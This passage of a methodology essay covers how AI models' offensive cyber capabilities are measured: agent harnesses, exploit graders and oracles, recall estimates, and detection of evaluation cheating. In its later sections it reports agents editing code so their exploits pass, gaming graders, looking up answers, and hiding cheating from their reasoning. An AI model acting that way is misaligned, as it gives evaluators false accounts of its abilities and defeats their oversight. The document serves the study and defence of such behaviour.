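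The claim may well be right for network attacks, but a reader can't tell how large the effect was. The 28 October edition of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) still tests all 30 of its models, including the top-ranked Claude Opus 5, without scaffolding. That is a sensible way to compare models, but by the firm's own argument it is a poor way to measure the danger from any of them. The update also shows how much a change of model alone can affect the result, since the best attack score of any Chinese model rose from 47 to 70 between the two editions.

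Provos makes the boldest claim for the harness in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, where he calls finding flaws "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". His framework, IronCurtain, divides the search of a codebase among specialised agents. A central agent decides which of them to send next by reading a running journal of what the others have tried, and never reads the code itself. Each agent starts with an empty context and reads what it needs from files. The agents must confirm a suspected flaw by running a test program, starting with one that isolates a single function and moving up to the whole system only if necessary.

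With this workflow, Opus 4.6 and the openly released model GLM 5.1 found previously unreported flaws in widely used open-source software. GLM 5.1 found one that was eighteen years old. Provos changed only the model for that run, so the workflow doesn't depend on one company's models. A search cost about $30 with Sonnet 4.6 and $150 with Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 cost about as much as Sonnet, although it used nearly three times as many tokens.

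These discoveries refute the idea that only restricted models can find zero-days. They don't show that the model is unimportant. Provos concedes that the workflow needs a model of a certain minimum quality, and a smaller model he tried couldn't run it at all. He also guided the stronger Opus 4.7 in working out how serious GLM's discovery was.

Provos's best-known example also needed help. Anthropic had publicised a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in the OpenBSD operating system, in code that Provos had added in 1998. He pointed an early version of the workflow at that code, which removed much of the difficulty, and it identified the flaw but did not demonstrate it. Opus 4.6 then demonstrated it with some manual steering. Provos later improved the workflow and says the next searches ran without steering, though he still had to guide one full demonstration.

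To show that orchestration made the difference, Provos would still need to run the same models on the same code without the workflow and report how many searches found nothing. Running Mythos Preview through the workflow would show whether orchestration closes the gap between models or improves them all by a similar amount.

### One puzzle or a whole network

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. The hard part is a long chain of reasoning about one program, and a harness can do little of that reasoning for the model. IronCurtain searches a whole codebase, which is too big to consider all at once, so something has to keep track of where the search has been and what is worth pursuing.

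Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested the same model on both sorts of task in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent keeps a task list and notes, and hands work to sub-agents, each with instructions written for its job. A separate module tries to reproduce every reported flaw before submission. When the context fills up, ARTEMIS summarises its progress and starts a new session.

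GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench tasks when run in ARTEMIS and 45.9% when run in CyAgent, a simple single-agent scaffold. The researchers attribute the difference, about one task in 40, to chance.

The agents then attacked a real university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission and staff watching. Ten security professionals attacked the same network for up to ten hours each. Every valid flaw earned points for its severity and for the difficulty of finding and exploiting it.

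| Scaffold | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Claude Sonnet 4, with several supervising models | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 19.4 |

The professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4, and the better ARTEMIS configuration beat nine of the ten. GPT-5 scored nearly three times as much in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent, although it had performed almost the same in both on the CTFs. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep going, which a puzzle on one machine seldom requires, but adds no security knowledge.

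It is unclear how much of this difference comes from planning and how much from persistence. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, whereas ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which the researchers counted ten. A message telling Codex to carry on, like the coaching in ExploitBench, might have recovered some of the difference, but nobody tried it. Each configuration also had only one run, and the researchers say their samples are too small for statistical tests. GPT-5 in ARTEMIS "outperformed half the professionals" only because it beat the fifth of them by 0.2 points.

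The table also supports the other side of the dispute. Within ARTEMIS, changing the models moved the score by 42 points, more than the 34 points GPT-5 gained from changing the scaffold. In CyAgent, the two models were only four points apart. The comparison is imperfect because the higher-scoring ARTEMIS run used a mixture of models as the supervisor, but it suggests that a weak scaffold can hide differences between models because none gets far enough for them to show.

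ARTEMIS missed some flaws that the professionals found, so the researchers gave GPT-5 in ARTEMIS hints about four of them. It found each one when the hint was detailed enough. It usually had more trouble recognising what was worth attacking than carrying out the attack. Other misses came from its tools. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control web page that ARTEMIS couldn't operate properly because it had no graphical browser. But working from the command line let ARTEMIS break into an old server whose page the professionals' browsers refused to load.

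Long tasks seem to expose weaknesses in both the model and the harness. AISI found that one open-weight model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow security tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on longer attacks against simulated networks.

Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) built D-CIPHER, an earlier multi-agent system, for CTFs, where ARTEMIS later showed no clear gain. They modelled it on the teams that enter human competitions. One agent explores the task and writes the opening prompt. A planner then assigns jobs to executors, which start afresh on each job and report back only a summary. The planner has no tools for analysing compiled programs, to keep it from trying to solve the puzzle by itself.

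D-CIPHER, an elaborate scaffold, set records on three benchmarks in February 2025, including 22.5% on Cybench. In their comparison table, Lin and colleagues list the same Cybench score for o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, in the simpler CyAgent scaffold, and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in CyAgent later that year. The test settings may have differed, but a newer model in a simple scaffold had more than doubled D-CIPHER's score within months.

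### Putting expertise into the harness

Incalmo does part of the model's work as well as organising it. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built Incalmo to address the failures of models attacking networks through a command line. The models wasted effort on irrelevant steps, got commands wrong and lost track of the machines they had already taken over. In Incalmo, the model chooses among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary programs written by experts carry them out. Other parts of the system record what the attacker knows and suggest possible routes. Anthropic, which took part in the research, compares Incalmo to a translator between the model's plans and the computer's commands.

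The researchers built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and made five attempts at each, with a limit of 75 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained at least one important target in 37 networks with Incalmo, and in three with an expert-written prompt and a command line. This measure is lenient because a single target in a single attempt counts, and Incalmo obtained every target in only nine networks. But it also succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, so luck can't account for the result.

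Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo with parts removed on a subset of ten networks. Without the high-level tasks, none of ten models succeeded on any network, even though they could choose from 19 ready-made smaller actions. Without access to the records and suggested routes, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Small models with Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks, compared with two for larger models that had only a command line.

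Whether this result belongs in an estimate of the model's ceiling depends on the permitted set H, as it did for the tiny model with hand-made exploits in the first section. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 carried out all five tasks itself instead of leaving them to the expert-written programs, it failed on all three networks tested. It succeeded on all three when it took over only the task of moving between machines. Much of the skill was therefore in the programs, which included a library of exploits for known flaws, so the 37 networks are a poor measure of what Sonnet 4 knows. They are a fair measure of what an attacker with Sonnet 4 could do if real attackers can get such a toolkit, and Incalmo's code is public.

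Specialisation also has a drawback, because a harness tuned to one kind of network can give a very high score there and zero elsewhere. When Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo with GPT-5 on the university network, it stalled while still surveying the machines and found nothing, which they attribute to its rigid sequence of tasks. A tester who had used only Incalmo there would have badly underestimated GPT-5.

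Incalmo helps weak models most because it takes over the steps they get wrong, whereas Project Naptime helps stronger models more. Naptime did far more for GPT-4 Turbo than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, since a model has to be good enough to use a debugger and similar tools. IronCurtain seems similar to Naptime, given that the smallest model couldn't run it. A tester looking for a strong model's upper limit will usually learn more from better general tools and longer runs, and one worried about small, freely available models should try something like Incalmo.

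### Whether newer models still need specialised harnesses

*AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's January 2026 report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the company's test networks with standard open-source tools, where earlier models had needed a custom toolkit, Incalmo. The toolkit might still help on most of the networks.

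*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents a more recent and deliberately small harness. It has 630 lines of code, compared with about 4,900 for the core of Incalmo. A planner keeps a list of tasks and passes them one by one to an executor, which runs commands, reports back and is then discarded. Happe and Cito intended the harness as a baseline for other researchers to compare with more elaborate designs.

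The target was a public practice network with three domains (groups of Windows machines under common administration). Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 each had five runs. Both took over at least one domain in every run and all three in three of the five. Opus compromised accounts more than twice as fast, at about 38 an hour against Gemini's 16, but each compromised account cost $0.74 with Opus and $0.11 with Gemini.

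Happe and Cito ask whether specialised security harnesses are just a temporary remedy for weak models. Their results fit that view but don't settle it, because they didn't run a specialised harness on the same network. Both models could also take over the whole network, which leaves little room for a better harness to show an advantage. Cochise is simple but still has some structure. In pilot runs, an even simpler agent written for software engineering broke into a first machine but never got through the later stages.

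They give several reasons to keep building harnesses even if doing so doesn't raise the strongest models' scores. Many organisations want small models they can run themselves, and those still benefit from extra structure. A harness that labels each step also lets researchers see, for example, how much of the budget went on replanning or on recovering from failed commands.

Evaluators should check whether a specialised harness still helps each time they test a new model. A harness that doubled the score of last year's model may add nothing to this year's, or may lower it by forbidding an approach that would have worked. Running the plain harness alongside the specialised one on a sample of tasks would reveal either problem, with far fewer runs than a full comparison.

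An off-the-shelf agent is sometimes enough. The research organisation RAND gave people a set of CTFs and the chatbots of August 2025. Even with eight hours, both novices and technically skilled participants almost never solved the harder ones, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same tasks to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the operator did little besides deal with frozen programs.

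Both the model and the harness had changed since the first study. The chatbots could only advise a person, who had to type the commands and report the results, while Claude Code ran commands and read the output itself. Separating their effects would take two more tests, one with the 2025 models in a coding agent and one with the 2026 models as chatbots. The distinction hardly matters for RAND's question of whether a novice can now do this, because the novice gets the new model and harness together.

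Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same target, which makes the time and cost figures slightly less reliable. Resetting the target before every attempt would have prevented this.

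## Checking that an attack succeeded

Longer runs and better scaffolds lead models to claim more successes, so testers must check which claims are true. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that when nobody checks, agents searching for flaws may edit the source code until their exploit works, then report the flaw they created. They may also write a test that proves something trivial, such as that a function for running commands runs commands, or build a working exploit that gives attackers nothing they didn't already have.

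In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, Brumley explained that an input that makes the program misbehave can distinguish a discovery from a hallucination, while naming a suspicious function can't. He added that the check has to match the skill being tested. A crash is enough for an exercise in finding flaws, but an exercise in taking control needs stronger evidence, such as the target launching a program that it shouldn't be able to launch.

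### What each kind of check proves

An oracle can check for a flag, a crash, a difference between the vulnerable and patched versions of a program, the answer to a random challenge, or a change in the target. These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest evidence, although a careless check can be worse than a careful one of a weaker kind.

A correct flag shows that the model has the string but not how it got it. The model may have remembered the flag from training or found a route that the testers overlooked. AISI scores its security tests by flags, but its staff also read transcripts to check that cheating hasn't inflated the results. If the harness creates a new flag for every run, the model can't have remembered it. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang), which covers 40 critical flaws in real web applications, similarly replaces fixed secrets with ones that the harness generates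 when it starts. A flag check can also miss a success if the model never submits the flag.

A crash proves that the model's input reaches an error, but the error may not be the one the testers had in mind, as the accidental shortcut in Meta's memory corruption tests showed, and an attacker may not be able to do any harm with it. Crash checks also miss some flaws. Lee and Brumley found that flaws in the V8 compilers that turn JavaScript into machine code while a program runs rarely cause a crash, because the compiler produces wrong code without any visible memory error.

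Running the same input on the flawed and repaired versions of a program helps tie a crash to a particular flaw. CyberGym, a set of 1,507 flaws in open-source software, uses this check. An input passes only if it crashes the old version and runs cleanly on the new one (Yan, *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*). The check can still pass an input that used a different flaw, because a patch can also fix or hide other flaws. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examined 1,286 passes by one model, GLM-5.3, and judged that 89 had used a different flaw and that 10 lacked enough evidence to tell. Without those 99, the model's score fell from 85.3% to 78.8%. The audit also found inconsistent task materials in 338 tasks, but some of the wrong-flaw passes came from tasks without that problem. The audit's verdicts on individual passes still need independent validation.

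In a random challenge, the grader generates a secret after the model has written its exploit, and the exploit has to respond correctly. For example, to test an exploit that is supposed to read any part of a program's memory, the grader can put a random number somewhere in that memory and require the exploit to return it. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. A correct answer shows that the exploit has that ability on that version of the program. However, this check may reject an exploit that works only some of the time, and testers usually have to build the check into each target.

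Checking the target's state means looking for the result an attacker would want, such as a stolen record or an administrator login. CVE-Bench accepts any of eight such results. This kind of check can be the most convincing because it doesn't depend on the method, but only if the testers define the result precisely. Zhu and colleagues found several definitions that were too loose:

- In some tasks, the agent had to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The harness checked only whether anyone had contacted the server, so agents contacted it directly.
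- In others, the harness searched the database's log for a command used in a certain attack. Agents could pass by placing the command where the database never ran it.
- In two tasks, the harness counted a failed login as a success.

Restricting access to a forbidden server lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%. Requiring agents to extract actual data, instead of just leaving a command in the log, lowered them by up to 32.5%. An unchanged target can also mislead testers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a customer-service test in which 38% of the airline tasks were deliberately impossible. The right outcome was to change nothing, so an agent that did nothing passed those tasks.

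### ExploitBench's grader

Lee and Brumley combined several of these checks in ExploitBench, which scores 16 capabilities in five tiers.

| Tier | Capabilities | What the exploit has to do | How the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | Reach the function and the lines that the patch changed | Records which code runs |
| Triggering | 3 | Make the flaw cause a visible error | Compares the flawed and repaired versions |
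| Control inside the sandbox | 4 | Locate and forge objects, and read and change memory, within V8's walled-off region | Random challenges |
| Control outside the sandbox | 5 | Locate three other regions of memory, and read and change memory anywhere in the program | Random challenges |
| Takeover | 2 | Redirect the program to a chosen address, and run the attacker's own code | A random address, and a random label that the attacker's code has to set |

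The model can freely edit and rebuild V8 while it works. When it submits an exploit, the grader runs the file on untouched copies that the model can't alter, so changing the source code to help the exploit is useless. The challenge results are sent through a separate channel from the program's printed output, so an exploit can't pass by printing the expected answer. The model sees only which capabilities it has demonstrated, so it can submit as often as it wants without learning the grader's secrets.

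Each submission goes through three rounds, with new secrets and a new memory layout every time. The grader gives credit for a capability only if the exploit demonstrates it in all three. If a model finds an object's address and hard-codes it into its exploit, the exploit may work in the first round, but the object will be at a different address in the second. Lee and Brumley audited the runs and found 429 submissions with such hard-coded addresses, none of which earned credit.

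The grading uses no AI model. The same submission with the same random seeds always gets the same result, whereas a model acting as judge might be inconsistent or biased. This matters most in the middle tiers, where a transcript may describe control over memory that the exploit doesn't have. The drawback is that the checks needed about 1,000 lines of V8-specific code, and another program would need its own.

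### Partial credit and unreliable exploits

With the plain runner, eight of the nine models never ran their own code on any flaw, so a pass/fail test would have given them all zero. The tiers separate these eight into two groups. Four usually got no further than triggering a flaw, while the other four, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, often gained some control inside the sandbox but almost never got out of it. Knowing which group a model was in would help an evaluator judge how close its successor might come to a full attack.

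The tiers are a more useful summary than the number of capabilities, because the steps aren't equally hard. A model that reaches the patched code and triggers a crash can earn 5 of the 16 capabilities without starting the difficult part of writing an exploit. Even those five may take little skill, since every model receives the patch and some patches include a test that triggers the flaw. Models also don't always reach the tiers in order. In one run, Mythos Preview gained control inside the sandbox before it produced a crash that counted.

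Requiring success in all three rounds keeps out lucky guesses, but it can also reject exploits that work only some of the time. If an exploit works with probability q in each round, independently, it passes with probability q³. An exploit that works 80% of the time passes 51% of the time, and one that works half the time passes only 12.5% of the time. Because ExploitBench never revokes credit, submitting the 50% exploit ten times would raise its chance of passing at least once to about 74%. But a model that sees its exploit fail may well rewrite it instead of trying it again.

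Lee and Brumley accept this loss because they want to measure reliable exploits. The loss matters most when an attacker can retry, because an exploit that works half the time is then almost as useful as one that always works. Even experts' exploits can be unreliable. Cheng and colleagues report that the publicly known exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that was nearly certain to work. A strict grader might have given the public exploits no credit. Testers could keep this information by also reporting how many of the three rounds succeeded.

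### ExploitGym's two totals

ExploitGym covers much more varied software than ExploitBench. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues give the agent a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorised code on a separate target and retrieves a flag. The harness generates the flag for each run and stores it where ordinary users cannot access it.

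The flag shows that the agent broke in but not which flaw it used, and old versions of real software often have several. A second AI agent therefore reads the transcript and the exploit files and judges whether the attack relied on the intended flaw. An attempt counts as a success only if it passes both checks.

| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the intended flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
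| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Mythos Preview captured 69 flags without using the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues read transcripts of such attempts by various models. Usually, the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it was given. Less often, it decided that the given flaw couldn't be exploited and looked for another, occasionally by fuzzing.

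A software company that wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is needs the 157, because a break-in through another flaw isn't evidence about that one. The 157 is also better for comparing how well models develop an exploit from the same starting point. An evaluator who wants to know how often the model can take over targets like these needs the 226. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so leaving out the 69 break-ins through other flaws would understate the model's ability to break in.

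The choice also affects comparisons between models. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 tasks if only the intended flaw counts, but by 16 if every flag counts. The 69 extra flags aren't a count of zero-days, because an agent may already know about public flaws in an old version, and the judge also rejects attempts that copy a known exploit.

Both totals come from tests with several standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues later switched them back on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120.

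The figure of 157 also depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues tested two judges on 58 attempts that human experts had labelled, 30 of which used the intended flaw. Codex with GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two, which had used different flaws. In most of the experiment, both judges assessed each captured flag and people settled any disagreements. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 attempts.

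For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, though, Claude Code was the only judge. In testing, it wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 attempts that used other flaws, or about 7%. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would belong with the 69 attempts judged to have used other flaws. The sample is small, so the true number could be higher or lower, but an error of this size wouldn't change the overall result or the total of 226, which doesn't depend on a judge.

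ExploitGym and ExploitBench differ on what counts as running code. ExploitGym accepts any unauthorised route to a helper program that prints the flag. ExploitBench requires the attacker's code to run in the part of V8 that executes a web page's JavaScript, and it rejects exploits that finish by launching an existing program. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that ExploitGym's check is better for counting flaws that allow any kind of code execution. Their check in ExploitBench is meant to show how close a model comes to a real attack on a browser.

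### Searching without an answer key

Both benchmarks start with a known flaw. If a model has to search for unknown flaws, testers have no patch to compare against and no list of correct answers.

In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the model attacks a real system, such as a phone or a database, to achieve a specific goal, such as reading a protected file. Irregular doesn't plant any flaws or prescribe a method, but it hides a flag that the system reveals only if the model reaches the goal. The harness can therefore confirm a complete success even if nobody knew in advance how to achieve it.

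Irregular also plants markers to detect partial progress. For example, a phone's browser shouldn't be able to find out which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a distinctive name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably bypassed the browser's restrictions. Testers still have to rule out that the name leaked through the harness. The model may have found an unknown flaw even if it never reaches the goal. It may also make progress without touching a marker.

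Human experts interpret the attempts whose outcome automatic checks can't determine. An AI scoring agent can help the experts, but it can't replace the flag as proof of full success. Irregular calibrates the agent against attempts that experts have graded.

A failure is harder to interpret, since there may have been no way into the system. Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the system's complexity, its defences and how closely people have already examined it, then adjusts the predictions based on what models achieved. This is reasonable, but it makes the difficulty ratings partly dependent on the models they are used to measure. Irregular therefore judges a model on the whole set of challenges instead of any single one.

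Real systems also change as companies update them. To keep results comparable, Irregular uses snapshots, which fix the challenges, software versions, starting conditions and scoring rules. A fixed version still becomes easier to attack once somebody publishes a flaw in it, so Irregular warns against comparing one model's result from June with another's from September, even on the same snapshot.

In Cloudflare's search of its own code, an agent that reports a flaw must identify who the attacker would be and what security boundary the attack would cross, and supply a test that demonstrates the flaw on the unedited code. An ordinary program checks that the files named in the report exist. A separate agent then tries to disprove the report. It can't submit findings of its own, which keeps it on that task. Reports that survive go to a second system, where a different model checks whether an attacker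 could reach the flaw in the software Cloudflare actually runs.

By June 2026, the search had produced 20,799 possible flaws, of which about 12,057 remained after the first round of checks. Reports from another search tool brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 reports that were low-risk or concerned the wrong code, leaving 7,245 for its engineers.

These numbers measure how much the agents discarded, not how often they were right. The share of reports that failed the first check fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare credits to giving the searching agents better background information. A more lenient checker could have produced the same drop. Cloudflare could test which explanation is right by mixing in reports it already knows to be true or false and counting how many the checker judges correctly.

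### Precision and recall

Suppose a model searches a program and submits 100 reports. Experts find that 60 describe real flaws and 40 are wrong. The 60 include 15 repeats, so the model has found 45 different flaws. Suppose also that the program contains 90 flaws, a number nobody would know in practice.

Precision is the share of reports that are right:

60 / 100 = 60%.

Recall is the share of the existing flaws that the model found:

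45 / 90 = 50%.

If a checking agent then throws out 36 of the 40 wrong reports and 12 of the 60 right ones, 52 reports remain, 48 of them right, and precision rises to 92%. If nine of the discarded right reports were each the only one to describe a particular flaw, the number of different flaws reported falls from 45 to 36 and recall drops to 40%. Engineers would probably prefer the shorter list, but it understates the number of flaws the model found by a fifth.

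The total number of reports is weak evidence of a model's ability. A model could submit 1,000 reports by flagging every suspicious line and still find only 45 real flaws. The number of confirmed reports is better evidence, but several reports may describe the same flaw, and the number depends on how strict the checker is. It also depends on how many flaws the program has, since finding 45 out of 50 is a different achievement from finding 45 out of 5,000. And one flaw that gives an attacker full control may be harder to find than 45 minor ones.

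A single search also falls short of the model's ceiling. Cloudflare found that one run of its early, simpler tool caught only about half of the flaws that several runs did. Testers can use the overlap between runs to estimate what is still missing. If a second search also finds 45 flaws, and 30 of them are the same as in the first, then the first search caught two thirds of what the second one found. If it also caught two thirds of everything the model can find with this harness, the total is

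45 × 45 / 30 ≈ 68.

This is probably too low, because easy flaws tend to turn up in both searches. It also leaves out flaws the model could find only with a different harness.

Cloudflare doesn't claim a recall figure for its system because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in its code. Testers can measure recall on deliberately flawed programs. EthiBench compares a model's reports with 108 findings listed by experts, using an AI judge to match them, and credits each finding only once. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, points out that the list may be incomplete, in which case the harness could count a real discovery as a false alarm. It also notes that the judge reads the model's own report, so text in the report could influence the verdict.

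### Errors that lower the score

Other benchmarks also contain unsolvable tasks like the ten in InterCode CTF. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 639 command-line tasks for general-purpose agents and found 125 that no model had solved honestly. Of these, 14 had a broken oracle, 8 had infrastructure faults, 4 could be passed only by exploiting the grader, and 21 had no reliable evidence that anyone could solve them. The remaining 78 may have been too hard for the models.

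A task can also break after its designers have tested it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in a benchmark for agents that use desktop software. Some InterCode CTF tasks also broke when internet resources they relied on disappeared.

ExploitGym does not have a complete exploit for every task, so some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit. Together, the models solved 239 of the 898 tasks, including in some runs with a six-hour limit. Mythos Preview solved 157 with a two-hour limit, which is 17% of all tasks but 66% of those known to be solvable. The 66% overstates the model's success rate on solvable tasks, because the tasks that no model solved probably include some that were difficult but possible. Even so, the gap between 157 and 898 is a poor measure of the model's weakness.

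Graders can also reject a correct solution because the designers expected a different one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends accepting every solution that the task description allows and testing the grader on valid alternatives before using it. For a security task, testers could check that the grader accepts a known solution and a different valid one, and rejects an empty submission and a plausible fake.

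If testers know how often the grader makes mistakes, they can correct the score. Let p be the true success rate, r the chance that the grader rejects a real success, and f the chance that it accepts a failure. Then

measured rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f,

which gives

p = (measured rate − f) / (1 − r − f).

If the true success rate is 40%, r is 20% and f is 5%, the harness reports 35%. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the reported rate looks more accurate than the individual verdicts are. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of r and f. To estimate them, people have to check a sample of attempts, including some that the grader rejected.

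Sometimes the grader doesn't return a verdict. Generality Labs' adaptation of Lee and Brumley's benchmark treats a missing or incomplete grade as an error by default, rather than a score of zero, so that a crashed grader doesn't make a model look incapable. But an attempt also counts as an error when the model submits nothing because it can't work out how to proceed, and excluding those attempts could make its average too high. Testers need to report how many errors there were and find out what caused them. Cloudflare had a similar problem when error messages from a model provider arrived as ordinary text, which made searches that had never run look like searches that had found nothing.

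## Cheating, leaked answers and containment

A model can submit a correct flag that it memorised during training, found in a published solution or took from a part of the test environment that should have been off limits. Testers call this cheating, usually without implying intent to deceive. Enough of these false passes can make a score overstate the upper limit of the model's capability.

In late 2025 CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, published an account by Hamin and Edelman of the cheating it had found in its own tests of AI agents. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how testers have implemented it, so that the result is no longer a valid measurement. The definition applies regardless of the model's motives or whether anyone had told it the rules, because the score is misleading either way. CAISI's *Background* adds that cheating makes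 comparisons unfair to models that keep to the intent of their instructions.

Hamin and Edelman describe two kinds of cheating: solution contamination, where the model gets information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic check without doing the task. Solution contamination happens during the test, whereas training contamination, which Palisade looked for in its InterCode study, happens before it. A model can't have trained on a benchmark that came out after its release, but with an internet connection it may still look up the answers.

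### What a shortcut proves

Some shortcuts show no attack skill, while others show a skill that the testers weren't trying to measure. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the same move would help against a real target. Looking up a puzzle's solution wouldn't help, because nobody has published the solution to a company's private network. Finding a flag that a tester accidentally left in a configuration file, as happened when CAISI ran Cybench, wouldn't help either.

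Other cases are less clear. In one of CAISI's tests, GPT-4o was supposed to use a known flaw to make a server stop responding, but CAISI found that it had simply overloaded the server with data. Overloading a server is a real attack, but a crude one that doesn't show whether the model can exploit the flaw. The 69 flags that Mythos Preview captured through unintended flaws in ExploitGym are much better evidence of attack skill. A model that breaks into the computer where the answers are stored may also have done something harder than the task.

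Testers can exclude such runs from the score for the intended skill and report them separately, because deleting them all would discard evidence.

### Successful cheating in CAISI's tests

CAISI searched the transcripts of its past evaluations and found that successful cheating was fairly rare. Models looked up answers online in 0.3% of Cybench attempts. On CAISI's internal 15-task version of CVE-Bench, they passed 4.8% of attempts by crashing the server without using the intended flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, they looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of attempts and gamed the grader in 0.2%.

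The results behind these averages vary a lot. On Cybench, CAISI found three successful look-ups by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by any other model. If all three of GPT-5's had come in a single pass through the 40 tasks, they would have added 7.5 percentage points to its score. On CVE-Bench, successful cheating was concentrated in a few tasks where several models had found the same loophole, so fixing those tasks would remove most of it.

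Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison guessed at flags on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right.

To find these cases, CAISI gave each transcript to several AI reviewers, along with the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what should and shouldn't count. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept the cases that averaged at least 5, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

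Reviewers were much more reliable when they could see the intended solution, because CTF designers hide flags in so many ways that an honest solution can look like a shortcut. Reviewers can't have this help on tests such as Irregular's FrontierCyber, where nobody knows the solution in advance. The human checks removed false alarms but couldn't recover cases that all the reviewers had missed, so CAISI presents its rates as lower bounds.

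### Attempted cheating in AISI's tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts attempts to cheat whether or not they worked. It defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its explicit rules, that serves as a shortcut to the goal. An AI monitor read the models' reasoning and actions in AISI's security tests and labelled whole runs and single actions. AISI adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples to estimate how many attempts it missed.

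All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4's rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

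These rates are far higher than CAISI's mainly because they include failed attempts to cheat. After manually checking transcripts, AISI knows of no successful cheating left in its reported results, so the rates don't mean that its published scores are 8 to 14% too high.

AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that training methods matter more. But CAISI cites a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. The study used impossible versions of common benchmarks, so any pass had to be a cheat. Five models are too few to settle the question, and most of AISI's tasks, unlike the study's, could be solved honestly.

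Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. The models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning doesn't always reveal cheating either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of its cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. A monitor therefore has to examine a model's actions as well as its reasoning and answers.

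### Where 1,056 flags came from

Neither body traced the origin of every flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) did so for six leading models on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks, including Cybench and InterCode CTF. The models ran in the D-CIPHER scaffold with a limit of $3 per attempt and recovered 1,056 flags in 1,435 attempts.

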